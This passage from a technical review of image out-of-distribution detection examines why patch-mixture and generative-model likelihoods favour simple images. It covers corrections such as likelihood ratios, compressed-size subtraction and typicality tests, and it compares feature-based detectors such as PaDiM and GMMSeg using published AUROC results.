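An 8 by 8 patch has 249 possible positions along each side of the image. Seven of these cross the middle line, which leaves 242. So 242 × 242 = 58,564 of the 62,001 patches, or 94.5%, lie wholly inside one quadrant. Each of these patches appears unchanged at a different place in the rearranged picture and contributes the same log-likelihood. If the score used non-overlapping tiles counted from the corner, all 1,024 tiles would stay intact and the score would not change.

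The other 3,437 patches lie across the two seams. Suppose the swap lowers the log-likelihood of each by 100 nats, more than the gap between normal texture and strong noise in the two-component example. The average over the image would still fall by only 5.5 nats, while normal images in that example ranged from 29 to 118 nats depending on texture. A 5% quantile is more sensitive, because the seam patches make up just over 5% of the total, but it would change much only if nearly all of them scored lower than the rest of the picture. That is unlikely, because a seam is a straight edge between two areas, and photographs contain many such edges. Where the seam runs through plain wall or sky on both sides, there may be no visible edge.

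Shuffling the pieces of a small image can make a patch detector look more sensitive to arrangement than it would on a full-size photograph. The detector is responding to the seams between pieces, and a larger share of a small image's patches cross them. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, only 324 of the 625 patches (52%) avoid the seams. Cutting the picture into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffling them leaves just 16 patches intact.

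An experiment could shuffle an image's tiles at several tile sizes and score the results. *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023) illustrates this procedure in a study of normalizing flows, using a 32 by 32 picture and tiles ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. A patch mixture should give a very low score when the tiles are single pixels, because the shuffled picture is close to noise. The score should rise towards its original value as the tiles grow. Stacked mixtures should be better at detecting swapped quadrants, because the swap changes the label map, which the higher layer models.

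Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect than swapped quadrants because they have no seams. If all their patches closely resemble patches in the training photographs, every patch can score as normal, and so will any average, quantile or minimum of the scores. Changing the threshold or enlarging the mixture doesn't solve this, because no single patch contains the information that makes the object unfamiliar.

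### Noise, blur and fading

Noise is the change that a patch mixture should catch most reliably. For a Gaussian component with covariance matrix C, adding independent noise of variance s² to each pixel lowers a patch's log density by

½ s² tr(C⁻¹)

on average. The trace adds up one over the variance in each direction, so the loss is greatest for components that vary very little in some direction. This is why faint noise in the two-component example hurt smooth patches much more than textured ones. In a mixture, a more diffuse component may fit the noisy patch better and reduce the loss.

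Measurements on a related model agree with this. In *A monitoring and diagnostic approach for stochastic textured surfaces*, Bui and Apley (2017) trained a model to predict each pixel of a normal surface from its neighbours, then looked for places where the prediction errors changed. Inside a square of white noise, the errors varied far more than normal along all four lines examined. They state that for a defect to be detected, its pixels must behave differently from what their neighbours predict. A patch mixture depends on the same relations between neighbouring pixels, but stores them in covariance matrices.

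Under zero-mean components, fading always raises the score, which is the opposite of what noise does, so the two can cancel. Suppose a textured patch in the example loses half its contrast and then gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.13. The fading removes three quarters of the patch's variance and the noise puts back the same amount, so the expected score does not change, even though three quarters of the variance is now noise. Real components would penalize some of this noise because it fills in their low-variance directions, but a foggy picture from a noisy sensor could still score better than the noise alone would suggest.

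Blur can raise or lower the score in theory, but the available measurements suggest that it raises it. Diffusion models gave blurred faces higher likelihoods, and the smoother of Friedman and Weiss's restored photographs had the higher EPLL. Neither experiment ran a patch-mixture detector on blurred images.

### New textures and new objects

A zero-mean mixture should detect a new texture more easily if it has stronger contrast than the training images than if it has weaker contrast. A coarse weave has strong contrast in patterns that are rare in faces, so its patches should score low under a mixture trained on faces. Smooth plastic should score higher than weaves under a mixture trained on weaves. Xie and Mirmehdi's collages don't test this directly, because the mixture components have free means and the paired textures looked alike.

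Other density models have mostly detected new objects poorly. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), the plain likelihood from a whole-image model had an AUROC of 0.095 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, a nearly complete reversal of the correct order. Huang and colleagues found a partial exception in their image generator, which gave SVHN a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10. But the scores overlapped heavily, and the most common SVHN scores were also among the most common CIFAR-10 scores. A model can therefore rank the averages correctly and still detect individual images poorly.

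House numbers differ from animals in their surfaces as well as in the objects shown. The digits and clothes that Gepperth and Pfülb held out are a cleaner test of new objects, because their strokes and fabrics are much like those in the training images. The patch-based models detected these held-out images, but the detection came from the layer above the patches.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. If it looks like faint noise, a patch mixture should respond as it does to such noise, with lower scores in smooth areas and almost no change in textured ones. This protection is weak because the perturbation need not resemble random noise, and someone who knows how the detector works can account for its score when computing the perturbation.

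The evidence for using mixtures to detect unfamiliar images comes from models of a classifier's internal features. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) fits densities to these features and uses the log-likelihoods to detect both images from other datasets and adversarially altered ones. It compares Gaussian mixtures, and Gaussians with a separate covariance matrix for each class, with a baseline in which all classes share one covariance matrix. The more flexible densities usually did better, and where the baseline won, the margin was small. These results don't carry over to pixels, because an adversarial perturbation is designed to change the network's features a lot while changing the image only slightly, which makes it easier to detect in the features.

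### Probabilistic circuits and batches of images

Sum-product networks are a type of probabilistic circuit, as are some Gaussian mixtures. A mixture whose components treat pixels as independent is a circuit with one sum over several products. Larger circuits repeat sums and products many times, so they contain densities for many groups of pixels.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) uses these inner densities instead of only the final likelihood. Its method judges a batch of images together. For each image, it records the probabilities that selected parts of the circuit assign to the pixels they cover, then averages them over the batch. The trained circuit determines exactly what these averages should be for normal images. The method flags the batch if the distance between the two sets of averages exceeds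 a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate. Setting the threshold requires no held-out normal images.

The experiments used MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 black or white pixels. One digit was treated as normal and each of the others in turn as out-of-distribution (OOD). The table gives the share of OOD batches that each method detected. The typicality test checks whether a batch's likelihood is close to the normal value, so it can reject batches whose likelihood is too high as well as too low.

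| Images in batch | Inner densities | Final likelihood | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.498 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.980 |

For a single image, the new method was the worst of the three. Its advantage appears with ten images, because averaging cancels the differences between individual digits and leaves the difference between the classes. The method would help detect that a camera has begun to send the wrong kind of picture, but it would not help decide whether to trust the next picture. Bhumika K and colleagues also describe Membership Circuits (Wittelsbach and colleagues, 2026), a method for single images that combines tests at each part of a circuit into one result.

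Larger batches cause more false alarms, because averaging also exposes the circuit's own errors and normal batches begin to look abnormal. On held-out normal digits, the false alarm rate was 7.8% with ten images and 17.8% with 1,000. At the full size of 28 by 28 pixels, where the digits are harder to model, it reached 82.3% with 1,000 images.

Treating the patches of one photograph as a batch would cause the same difficulty. A 256 by 256 pixel photograph has 62,001 patches, enough to detect a very small mismatch with the mixture. But normal photographs differ widely in how much sky, foliage or brickwork they contain, and neighbouring patches share most of their pixels. A test that assumed 62,001 independent draws from the mixture would therefore reject nearly every photograph, including familiar ones.

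## Can the score be corrected for simple images?

Several corrections reduce the advantage of simple images, and some turn a reversed ranking into a nearly perfect one. Most compare an image's density with a second quantity that is also high for simple images. They were tested on neural models of whole images. Nobody seems to have tried them on a mixture model of pixel patches, so we can only infer from the formulas how they would behave there.

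### The best test between two known sources

Suppose one knows both the density p of ID images and the density q of OOD images. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933, gives the best rule for telling them apart. It flags an image x when

log q(x) − log p(x) > t

This rule catches the largest share of OOD images of any rule with the same false alarm rate. Li and colleagues pointed out that the plain threshold on log p(x) is the special case in which q, called the reference, is the same for every image.

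The ratio also does not depend on how the camera records brightness. A nonlinear brightness scale, such as the gamma correction in ordinary image files, multiplies the density by a different factor for each image, so it can change which of two images has the higher density. For any one image, the factor is the same for p and q, so it cancels in the ratio.

In practice, q is rarely known. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) note in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that ratio tests need an explicit alternative, which may be hard to supply. The corrections differ mainly in what they use in place of q.

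### A reference that includes faint patches

The earlier two-component mixture, with standard deviations of 0.02 for the smooth component and 0.15 for the textured one, illustrates the effect of a reference. The reference is an equal-weight mixture of six zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, so it covers patches from almost flat to very noisy.

Now take a smooth surface photographed through fog, so that every patch has a standard deviation of only 0.005. The scores in nats are:

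| Patch | log p | log q | log q − log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 186 | 243 | 56 |
| Typical smooth | 157 | 155 | −1.4 |
| Typical textured | 29 | 28 | −0.6 |
| Strong noise | −66 | −15 | 50 |

A threshold on the uncorrected score must be below 29 to accept a fully textured normal image, so it also accepts the foggy image, which averages 186. With the corrected score, a threshold of 2 accepts both kinds of normal image and flags the foggy one.

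The correction also removes the 128-nat gap between smooth and textured patches, which made the plain average hard to use. If strong noise covers a tenth of an ordinary image, the average corrected score rises from about −1 to about 4, higher than that of any normal image in the example.

Some faded images still pass. A textured patch faded to 13% of its contrast is identical to a typical smooth patch, so it gets the same score, −1.4. No choice of reference can change this, because the score depends only on the patch.

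### References trained on corrupted images

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* obtains its reference from the training images themselves. Its method replaces each pixel, with probability μ, by another brightness value chosen at random, and trains a second network of the same design on the results. Rates between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

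where p₀ is the density from the second network, called the background model. Low values indicate OOD images.

The argument for this ratio assumes that an image consists of a background and a meaningful part that are independent of each other. Replacing pixels damages the meaningful part but preserves the general statistics of the background. If both networks model the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio. For a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, so the background had a large effect on the uncorrected score.

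On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.973, and to 0.994 when training also penalised large weights in the background model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. These results depended on other OOD data, which Ren and colleagues used to choose μ and the penalty. They used NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces, for the first pair and greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 for the second.

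One of their comparisons suggests that the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not fully explain the improvement. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal images from perturbed ones. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log of the same density ratio, up to an additive constant. Yet the classifier's AUROC on MNIST was only 0.455. The digits resemble neither training set, so the result depends on how each network extrapolates to them.

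For a patch mixture, a reference based on Gaussian noise needs no second round of training. Adding noise of variance s² to every pixel changes each covariance matrix Cₖ to Cₖ + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. But this reference would not correct the preference for flat patches. For a single zero-mean component,

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = constant − ½ xᵀ(C⁻¹ − (C + s²I)⁻¹)x

The matrix in brackets is positive definite, so the ratio is still highest for a flat patch. In the two-component example with s = 0.1, the flat patch has a ratio of 103 nats, compared with 72 for a typical smooth patch and 2 for a textured one.

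The difference probably comes from the type of corruption. Replacing a tenth of the pixels leaves most of a black background exactly black, so both networks can predict it well. Gaussian noise changes every pixel, so an exactly flat patch is no longer especially likely under the background mixture.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary image compressor as the reference. They first tested whether simplicity alone raises the likelihood. Starting with random noise, they averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size until the whole image was a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between Glow's likelihood and PNG file size was −0.94. File size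 alone had an AUROC of 0.077 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, almost the same as the likelihood's 0.083.

Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length of the losslessly compressed image, and both terms are in bits per dimension. Higher values indicate OOD images. A compressor that stores x in L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so this is again the Neyman–Pearson ratio, with the compressor as a general model of images.

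Serrà and colleagues tried three compressors: PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC values were:

| OOD set | Likelihood | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

The score has no adjustable parameters, but the choice of compressor affects the result. JPEG2000 was the best compressor for SVHN and the worst for CelebA. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, JPEG2000 scored 0.493, no better than guessing, while FLIF scored 0.997.

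The smaller gains are less certain because the ID scores came from the model's training images. When Serrà and colleagues treated CIFAR-10's own test images as the OOD set, the FLIF version had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5. Overfitting may therefore account for part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100. The correction also reduced the AUROC for TinyImageNet under PixelCNN++ from 0.642 to 0.589.

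Correcting for file size should more than offset the effect of fading on a patch mixture's score. Halving a textured patch's contrast raises its log-likelihood by about 24 nats, but a good compressor would save about one bit for each of the 63 dimensions, or 44 nats. Subtracting the file size from the negative log-likelihood therefore makes the faded patch look about 20 nats more unusual than the original. This assumes that the compressor adapts fully to contrast and that the faded patch still spans many grey levels.

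The EPLL cannot be converted into bits, so one could score non-overlapping tiles instead. Alternatively, one could measure how average patch likelihood varies with file size among normal images and flag images that don't fit that pattern.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, where complexity mainly affects the parts of the likelihood estimate that come from low noise levels. It reports results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models.

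### Where file size misleads

An image's compressed size does not always predict its likelihood. In *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022), Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of a single colour. The compressed sizes were almost identical, but the log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to near 0 depending on the colour. For images made from a repeating sequence of colours, the compressed sizes varied a hundredfold while the likelihoods barely changed. Using the best of three compressors for each image did not fix either mismatch.

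A greyscale patch mixture with mean removal gives all uniform images the same score, so they would cause fewer problems. Repeating patterns could still cause errors, because a compressor can use repetition that extends far beyond a single patch.

In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) found further failures of the complexity score with variational autoencoders. It worked well with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, but poorly when the two were swapped. For several ID sets, it was also much worse at detecting random noise, which plain likelihood usually detects easily. They suggest that a correction can do well on a particular pair of datasets by overcorrecting the OOD likelihoods.

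Exchanging the datasets matters because the house numbers are simpler than the CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a low likelihood, so the plain threshold already detects them. But CIFAR-10 images also make larger files, so subtracting the file size lowers their score more. This can cancel the difference that made detection possible.

### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

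The typicality test leaves the density unchanged and also rejects images that score too high. For a batch of M images, Nalisnick and colleagues flag the batch when

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of M held-out normal images and choose the value that 99% of the batches fall below.

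This test also corresponds to a particular reference, in which every log-likelihood value is equally common among OOD images. Within this reference, OOD images with a given log-likelihood are distributed like ID images with that log-likelihood. If OOD images follow this reference, the best test flags images whose log-likelihoods are rare among ID images. If ID log-likelihoods form a single symmetric peak, the rare values are those furthest from its centre on either side.

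The test works much better on batches than on single images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods performed about as well. With Fashion-MNIST as the in-distribution set, the test flagged 14% of MNIST batches of two and all batches of ten. The comparison table in Serrà and colleagues lists these percentages in an AUROC column, but they are detection rates.

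Serrà and colleagues scored single images by the distance between each image's log-likelihood and the average for normal images. With Glow and CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it for CelebA from 0.621 to 0.458. A two-sided test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, so it is somewhat less able to detect images whose likelihoods are only slightly too low.

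When two sources have the same likelihoods, larger batches do not help distinguish them. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value. The CIFAR-10 images were closer to the estimated entropy than the held-out faces, so no threshold could reject them while accepting the faces.

A two-sided threshold on the average patch likelihood would probably catch only extreme cases. In the two-component example, normal images average from 29 nats if wholly textured to 157 if wholly smooth. The threshold would catch a blank image, which averages 188, but miss a textured image at half contrast, which averages about 53.

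Testing each patch against its most likely component would be more sensitive. The textured patch at half contrast has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 16 and the foggy patch about 4, both far below the usual range of 41 to 85, so the test would flag both. But it would also raise many false alarms, because real patches vary more in contrast than Gaussians predict. Components with heavier tails would reduce the false alarms but make fading harder to detect.

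### Modelling complexity and likelihood together

Instead of subtracting complexity, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, fit a Gaussian mixture to two measurements of each training image. One is C(x), its JPEG2000 size per dimension. The other is log p(z), where z is the vector of simple variables into which a normalizing flow transforms the image. They score a new image by

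log G(C(x), log p(z))

where G is the density of the two-variable mixture, and flag low values. The reference here is uniform over pairs of the two measurements, so the detector flags combinations that are rare among normal images.

Osada and colleagues argue that simple images move towards the centre of the flow's Gaussian. House numbers would otherwise lie outside the shell containing normal CIFAR-10 images, but their simplicity moves them inwards onto it. Their length of z then looks normal, and only file size separates them from CIFAR-10. Faces overlap with CIFAR-10 in file size but differ in the length of z.

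They test several corrections on the same datasets. In the table, the first dataset in each pair is the ID set, and "distance from shell" is the typicality test applied to the length of z. ResFlow and iResNet are flows that limit how much their transformations can stretch distances between images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | 0.542 | 0.657 | 0.015 |
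| Ratio to a general image model | 0.751 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| Complexity subtracted | 0.941 | 0.528 | 0.081 |
| Distance from shell | 0.479 | 0.895 | 0.976 |
| Joint mixture, Glow | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.980 |
| Joint mixture, ResFlow | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.660 |
| Joint mixture, iResNet | 0.875 | 0.623 | 0.896 |

Subtracting complexity almost completely reverses the ranking when SVHN is the ID set. The joint mixture avoids this because it learns which combinations are normal instead of applying a fixed subtraction. With Glow, the mixture scored above 0.83 on every OOD set in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments, but the other two flows were less reliable. With SVHN as the ID set, ResFlow scored 0.570 on photographs of towers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, iResNet scored 0.108 on noise averaged in 4×4-pixel blocks. Choosing Glow after seeing these results uses information about the OOD sets.

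The background ratio scored 0.542 on SVHN in Osada and colleagues' comparison, far below the 0.931 in its original test. The original test used PixelCNN++, while Osada and colleagues compared flow-based methods. Umapathi and colleagues used a simpler PixelCNN++ and also got worse results than the original test. They concluded that the ratio's success depends on the architecture.

The joint method would be easy to adapt to a patch mixture by replacing log p(z) with the average patch log-likelihood. There would be no need to convert the EPLL into bits, because the two-variable mixture learns how the EPLL relates to file size. The method would need normal images spanning the full range from smooth to textured, or it would flag unusually plain photographs as well as faded ones.

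### Gradients at several noise levels

Mahmood and colleagues replace the density with the length of its gradient:

‖∇ log p_σ(x)‖

Here p_σ is the density after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The gradient points towards more likely images, and its length is the rate at which the log density rises in that direction. The network learns these gradients by denoising. The Gaussian mixture described earlier then models their lengths.

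A single noise level is not enough, because the gradient is also zero at the top of a small peak far from the normal data. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional density whose normal values are around 10, with a small outlying peak at 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 only flattens the outlying peak. A standard deviation of 20 merges it with the tail of the main peak, so the gradient there points towards the normal data. But that much noise makes outliers close to the normal data harder to detect, so Mahmood and colleagues use a range of levels.

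With SVHN as the ID set and TinyImageNet as the OOD set, the method had an AUROC of 1.000 and accepted no OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. This direction is easier because TinyImageNet images are more complex than the house numbers in SVHN.

A patch mixture needs no network for this, because the gradient has an exact formula. For one zero-mean component it is −(C + σ²I)⁻¹x, so fading a patch shortens the gradient in proportion. In the two-component example, the gradient lengths are:

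| Patch | No added noise | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 99 | 1.7 |
| Typical smooth | 397 | 6.9 |
| Typical textured | 53 | 52 |

Without added noise, the foggy patch's gradient length falls between those of the two normal kinds of patch, so a simple threshold would miss it. At the higher noise level, its gradient is shorter than theirs. A mixture fitted to the lengths at both noise levels could therefore flag the patch even though its density is high. Gradients also don't depend on a normalising constant, so the method could use the gradient of the EPLL, which isn't normalised.

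### Changing the image instead of the reference

Chauhan and colleagues reduce the effect of contrast before they compute the likelihood. They replace each pixel value v with

(v − a)/r

where a is the image's 5th percentile of brightness and r is the difference between its 95th and 5th percentiles. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off. They combine this contrast stretching with a second correction that divides the likelihood by the value it would have if the autoencoder reproduced the image perfectly. For a model trained on faces, the AUROC values on four other photograph collections rose from between 0.47 and 0.79 to between 0.85 and 0.88. Results with CIFAR-10 as the ID set remained poor.

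Contrast stretching would stop a patch mixture from assigning higher likelihoods to uniformly faded images than to the originals. Fading changes the percentiles used for stretching in the same way as the pixels, so a faded copy and its original become the same image after stretching, apart from rounding, and get the same score. The detector therefore could not flag an image for being faded. That would suit a system in which lighting varies harmlessly, but not one that has to detect a fogged lens.

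Umapathi and colleagues compare each image with several altered versions of itself. They subtract the log-likelihood of each rotated, mirrored or rearranged copy from that of the original and add up the differences. These changes keep most local detail but disturb the larger structure, so if a model has learned this structure, the log-likelihood should drop more for normal images than for out-of-distribution ones. With seven rotations and reflections, PixelCNN++ reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

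This correction is unlikely to help a patch mixture, because rearranging the quarters of a large photograph leaves nearly all its patches intact. Rotating the image changes the score only if some orientations are more common than others in the training patches.

### The cost of a convenient reference

In the foggy-image example, the correction worked because the reference contained a component for very faint patches. Removing the components at 0.005 and 0.01 and giving the other four equal weights lowers the foggy patch's corrected score from 56 nats to −1, which makes it look as normal as any other patch. Detection therefore depends on whether the person choosing the components thought of fog, and choosing them after seeing the foggy image would make detection look perfect.

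In this example, a broader reference could include many kinds of change, such as fading, noise and several strengths of blur, without losing much power against any of them. Giving a component a weight of one sixth lowers the log density by at most log 6, or 1.8 nats, compared with using that component alone. This is far less than the 56 nats gained on the foggy patch. However, someone has to think of each kind of change beforehand.

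A fair test would fix the reference and all its settings before using any of the OOD sets, then include pairs of datasets tested both ways, with each set as the ID set in turn. Chauhan and colleagues found that the background ratio also failed in one direction with variational autoencoders. It worked very well when SVHN was the ID set and CelebA the OOD set, but not when they swapped the two.

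## Does modelling patches of learned features work better than pixels?

The corrections so far adjust the score but still model pixels. Another approach fits the density to learned features instead. A neural network trained on photographs turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each location, and a Gaussian or a mixture can model these feature patches just as it models squares of pixels. Such densities detect defects and unfamiliar objects well in several tests, but it is less clear how much the density contributes to these results.

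### What a feature patch contains

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a set of feature vectors. In the early layers, each vector depends on a small area of the image and responds to edges and colours. In later layers, it depends on a much larger area and responds to textures and parts of objects. A network that recognises dogs has to treat two dogs' ears alike even if they were photographed in different light and their pixels differ greatly. Feature vectors with similar values therefore tend to share content, whereas similar pixel vectors share only brightness values.

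Modelling patches of learned features eases two problems of pixel mixtures. A flat patch no longer lies at the centre of every component, because the components have free means and a plain wall is one kind of content among many. An unfamiliar object made of ordinary texture can also stand out, because each feature vector depends partly on the image around its patch.

Ding and colleagues trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images and another on the vectors that a ResNet-18 classifier computes for those images. The pixel model gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, as earlier models had done, while the feature model did the opposite. The comparison is not quite even, since the classifier had learned from CIFAR-10's category labels and the pixel model had not.

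### One Gaussian for each position

Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020), in *PaDiM*, applied the idea to industrial defects. Their method needs only normal images and does not train the network any further:

1. Resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crop the central 224 by 224, and pass it through a network already trained on ImageNet.
2. At each position, join the vectors from three layers into one. Later layers have coarser grids, so neighbouring positions share some of their values. With the smallest network, this gives a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 448 values each, of which the method can keep 100 chosen at random.
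3. For each position (i, j), compute the mean μᵢⱼ and the covariance matrix over the N training images:

Σᵢⱼ = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ (xᵢⱼᵏ − μᵢⱼ)(xᵢⱼᵏ − μᵢⱼ)ᵀ + εI

4. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance of the vector at each position from μᵢⱼ, using the covariance matrix Σᵢⱼ.
5. Arrange the distances as a map of likely defects, smooth it, and take its highest value as the score for the whole image.

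The term εI, with ε = 0.01, makes the covariance matrix invertible. The larger version of the method keeps 550 values per position but has only about 240 training images per product, so the training data do not vary in at least 311 directions. In those directions, ε alone sets the variance. A deviation of 0.1 from the mean along one of them adds 1 to a new vector's squared distance, whatever that direction represents.

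A Gaussian log-likelihood would also include −½ log det Σᵢⱼ, which is larger at positions where normal images vary little. The Mahalanobis distance leaves this term out, but the mean vector still scores as the most normal, even if no real product looks like that.

Defard and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, with and without defects. The table compares it with SPADE, which uses the same network and measures distances to stored features of normal images. For localisation, the AUROC compares defective and normal pixels rather than whole images.

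| Test | SPADE | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, textures | 0.929 | 0.969 |
| Localisation, objects | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Localisation, all | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Localisation, misaligned images | 0.872 | 0.922 |
| Detection of defective images | 0.855 | 0.953 |

With a different network, detection rose to 0.979. Large defects dominate the localisation figures because they contain more pixels.

Fitting a separate Gaussian for each position is a disadvantage when the images are misaligned. In MVTec, each object sits in the same place in every photograph. When Defard and colleagues rotated the images by up to 10 degrees and cropped them at random, each Gaussian had to cover several parts of the object. But modelling each position separately also lets the method detect a familiar part in the wrong place, such as a swapped quadrant, which a pixel patch mixture almost entirely misses.

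With the smallest network, the three layers scored between 0.948 and 0.957 separately, 0.960 when the method added their distances, and 0.971 when one Gaussian modelled them jointly. The correlations between fine and coarse features therefore help detect defects. In a separate experiment, using 100 randomly chosen values gave 0.967, while using the 100 directions with the greatest variance gave 0.935, because directions in which normal products vary a lot are often poor for detecting defects.

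These results are now mainly of historical interest, because scores this close to 1 leave little room to tell newer methods apart. In *SoftPatch+*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say that mainstream detectors do well on academic datasets but less well in practice, where images of defective products get into the training set. They still use MVTec, but add defective samples to the training set at rates from 10% to 40%.

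A single Gaussian is vulnerable to defective images in the training set. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 in normal images and 6 in defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If a tenth of the training images have the defect at the same position, the fitted mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to about 2.1. The defect then lies 2.6 standard deviations from the mean instead of 6. *SoftPatch+* first scores each training patch against the others at its position. It then discards the most suspicious patches overall and compares new patches with the rest.

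### One mixture for all positions

Images from a camera in a moving car have no fixed layout. The same position may show sky, a building or a bus, so a single Gaussian there would fit badly. *GMMSeg* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the same mixtures at every position, as a pixel patch mixture does.

Their system performs semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel of an image a category such as road or car. The network computes a vector x of 64 values for each pixel, using the surrounding image as context. Each category c has its own mixture of five Gaussians with equal weights:

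p(x | c) = (1/5) Σₘ N(x; μ꜀ₘ, Σ꜀ₘ)

The covariance matrices are diagonal, so the components ignore correlations between features. For street scenes with 19 categories there are 95 components. The system gives each pixel the category with the highest density, and its score for unfamiliarity is

−max꜀ p(x | c)

so a pixel looks unfamiliar if it fits no known category.

Unlike PaDiM, GMMSeg trains the network and the densities together. The network learns to classify pixels, while a version of expectation-maximisation fits the mixtures to the current features. Because the features keep changing, the method takes one fitting step at a time and keeps a store of recent vectors. On a general segmentation dataset, joint training raised a standard accuracy measure to 46.0%, from 31.6% for mixtures fitted afterwards to the features of an ordinary classifier.

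Liang and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and then tested detection of objects outside its categories. Fishyscapes Lost & Found shows obstacles such as crates on the road, and Road Anomaly shows unusual objects in unusual road conditions. The first three rows below use the same network design. The false alarm rate is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

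| Score | Lost & Found, AUROC | False alarms | Road Anomaly, AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.870 | 45.6% | 0.738 | 68.4% |
| One Gaussian per category | 0.925 | 30.2% | 0.767 | 59.2% |
| GMMSeg | 0.973 | 13.1% | 0.847 | 47.9% |
| GMMSeg, newer network | 0.978 | 12.6% | 0.894 | 44.3% |

A false alarm rate of 13.1% is still high for a car, since it means wrongly flagging about 260,000 pixels in an image of two million. The gain over one Gaussian per category cannot be attributed to the mixture alone, because the single Gaussians used features from a pretrained network.

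A more informative comparison uses the same mixtures but trains all their parameters only for classification. This version's segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes was 81.0%, compared with 81.1% when the mixtures were fitted as densities, but its AUROC on Lost & Found was only 0.898. Fitting densities helped to detect unfamiliar objects without improving the recognition of familiar ones. However, the two versions also learned different features, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of fitting densities.

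Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extend joint training to whole images in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*. They expand each image's features into 8,192 values, divide these into groups, and fit a Gaussian to each group for each category. Their detector sums weighted Mahalanobis distances because the determinants needed for a true density cause numerical overflow. They call the model a mixture, although each Gaussian describes only part of the feature vector, whereas each component of a standard mixture is a possible source of the whole vector.

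### Likelihoods of whole-image features

Two studies from 2025 test likelihood itself on learned features. Both represent each image as a single vector, so they provide only indirect evidence about patch mixtures.

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on the vectors from several encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. The ID set was ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD sets for methods that use no category labels for detection. The residual score measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of variation.

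| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| ViT classifier | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.952 |

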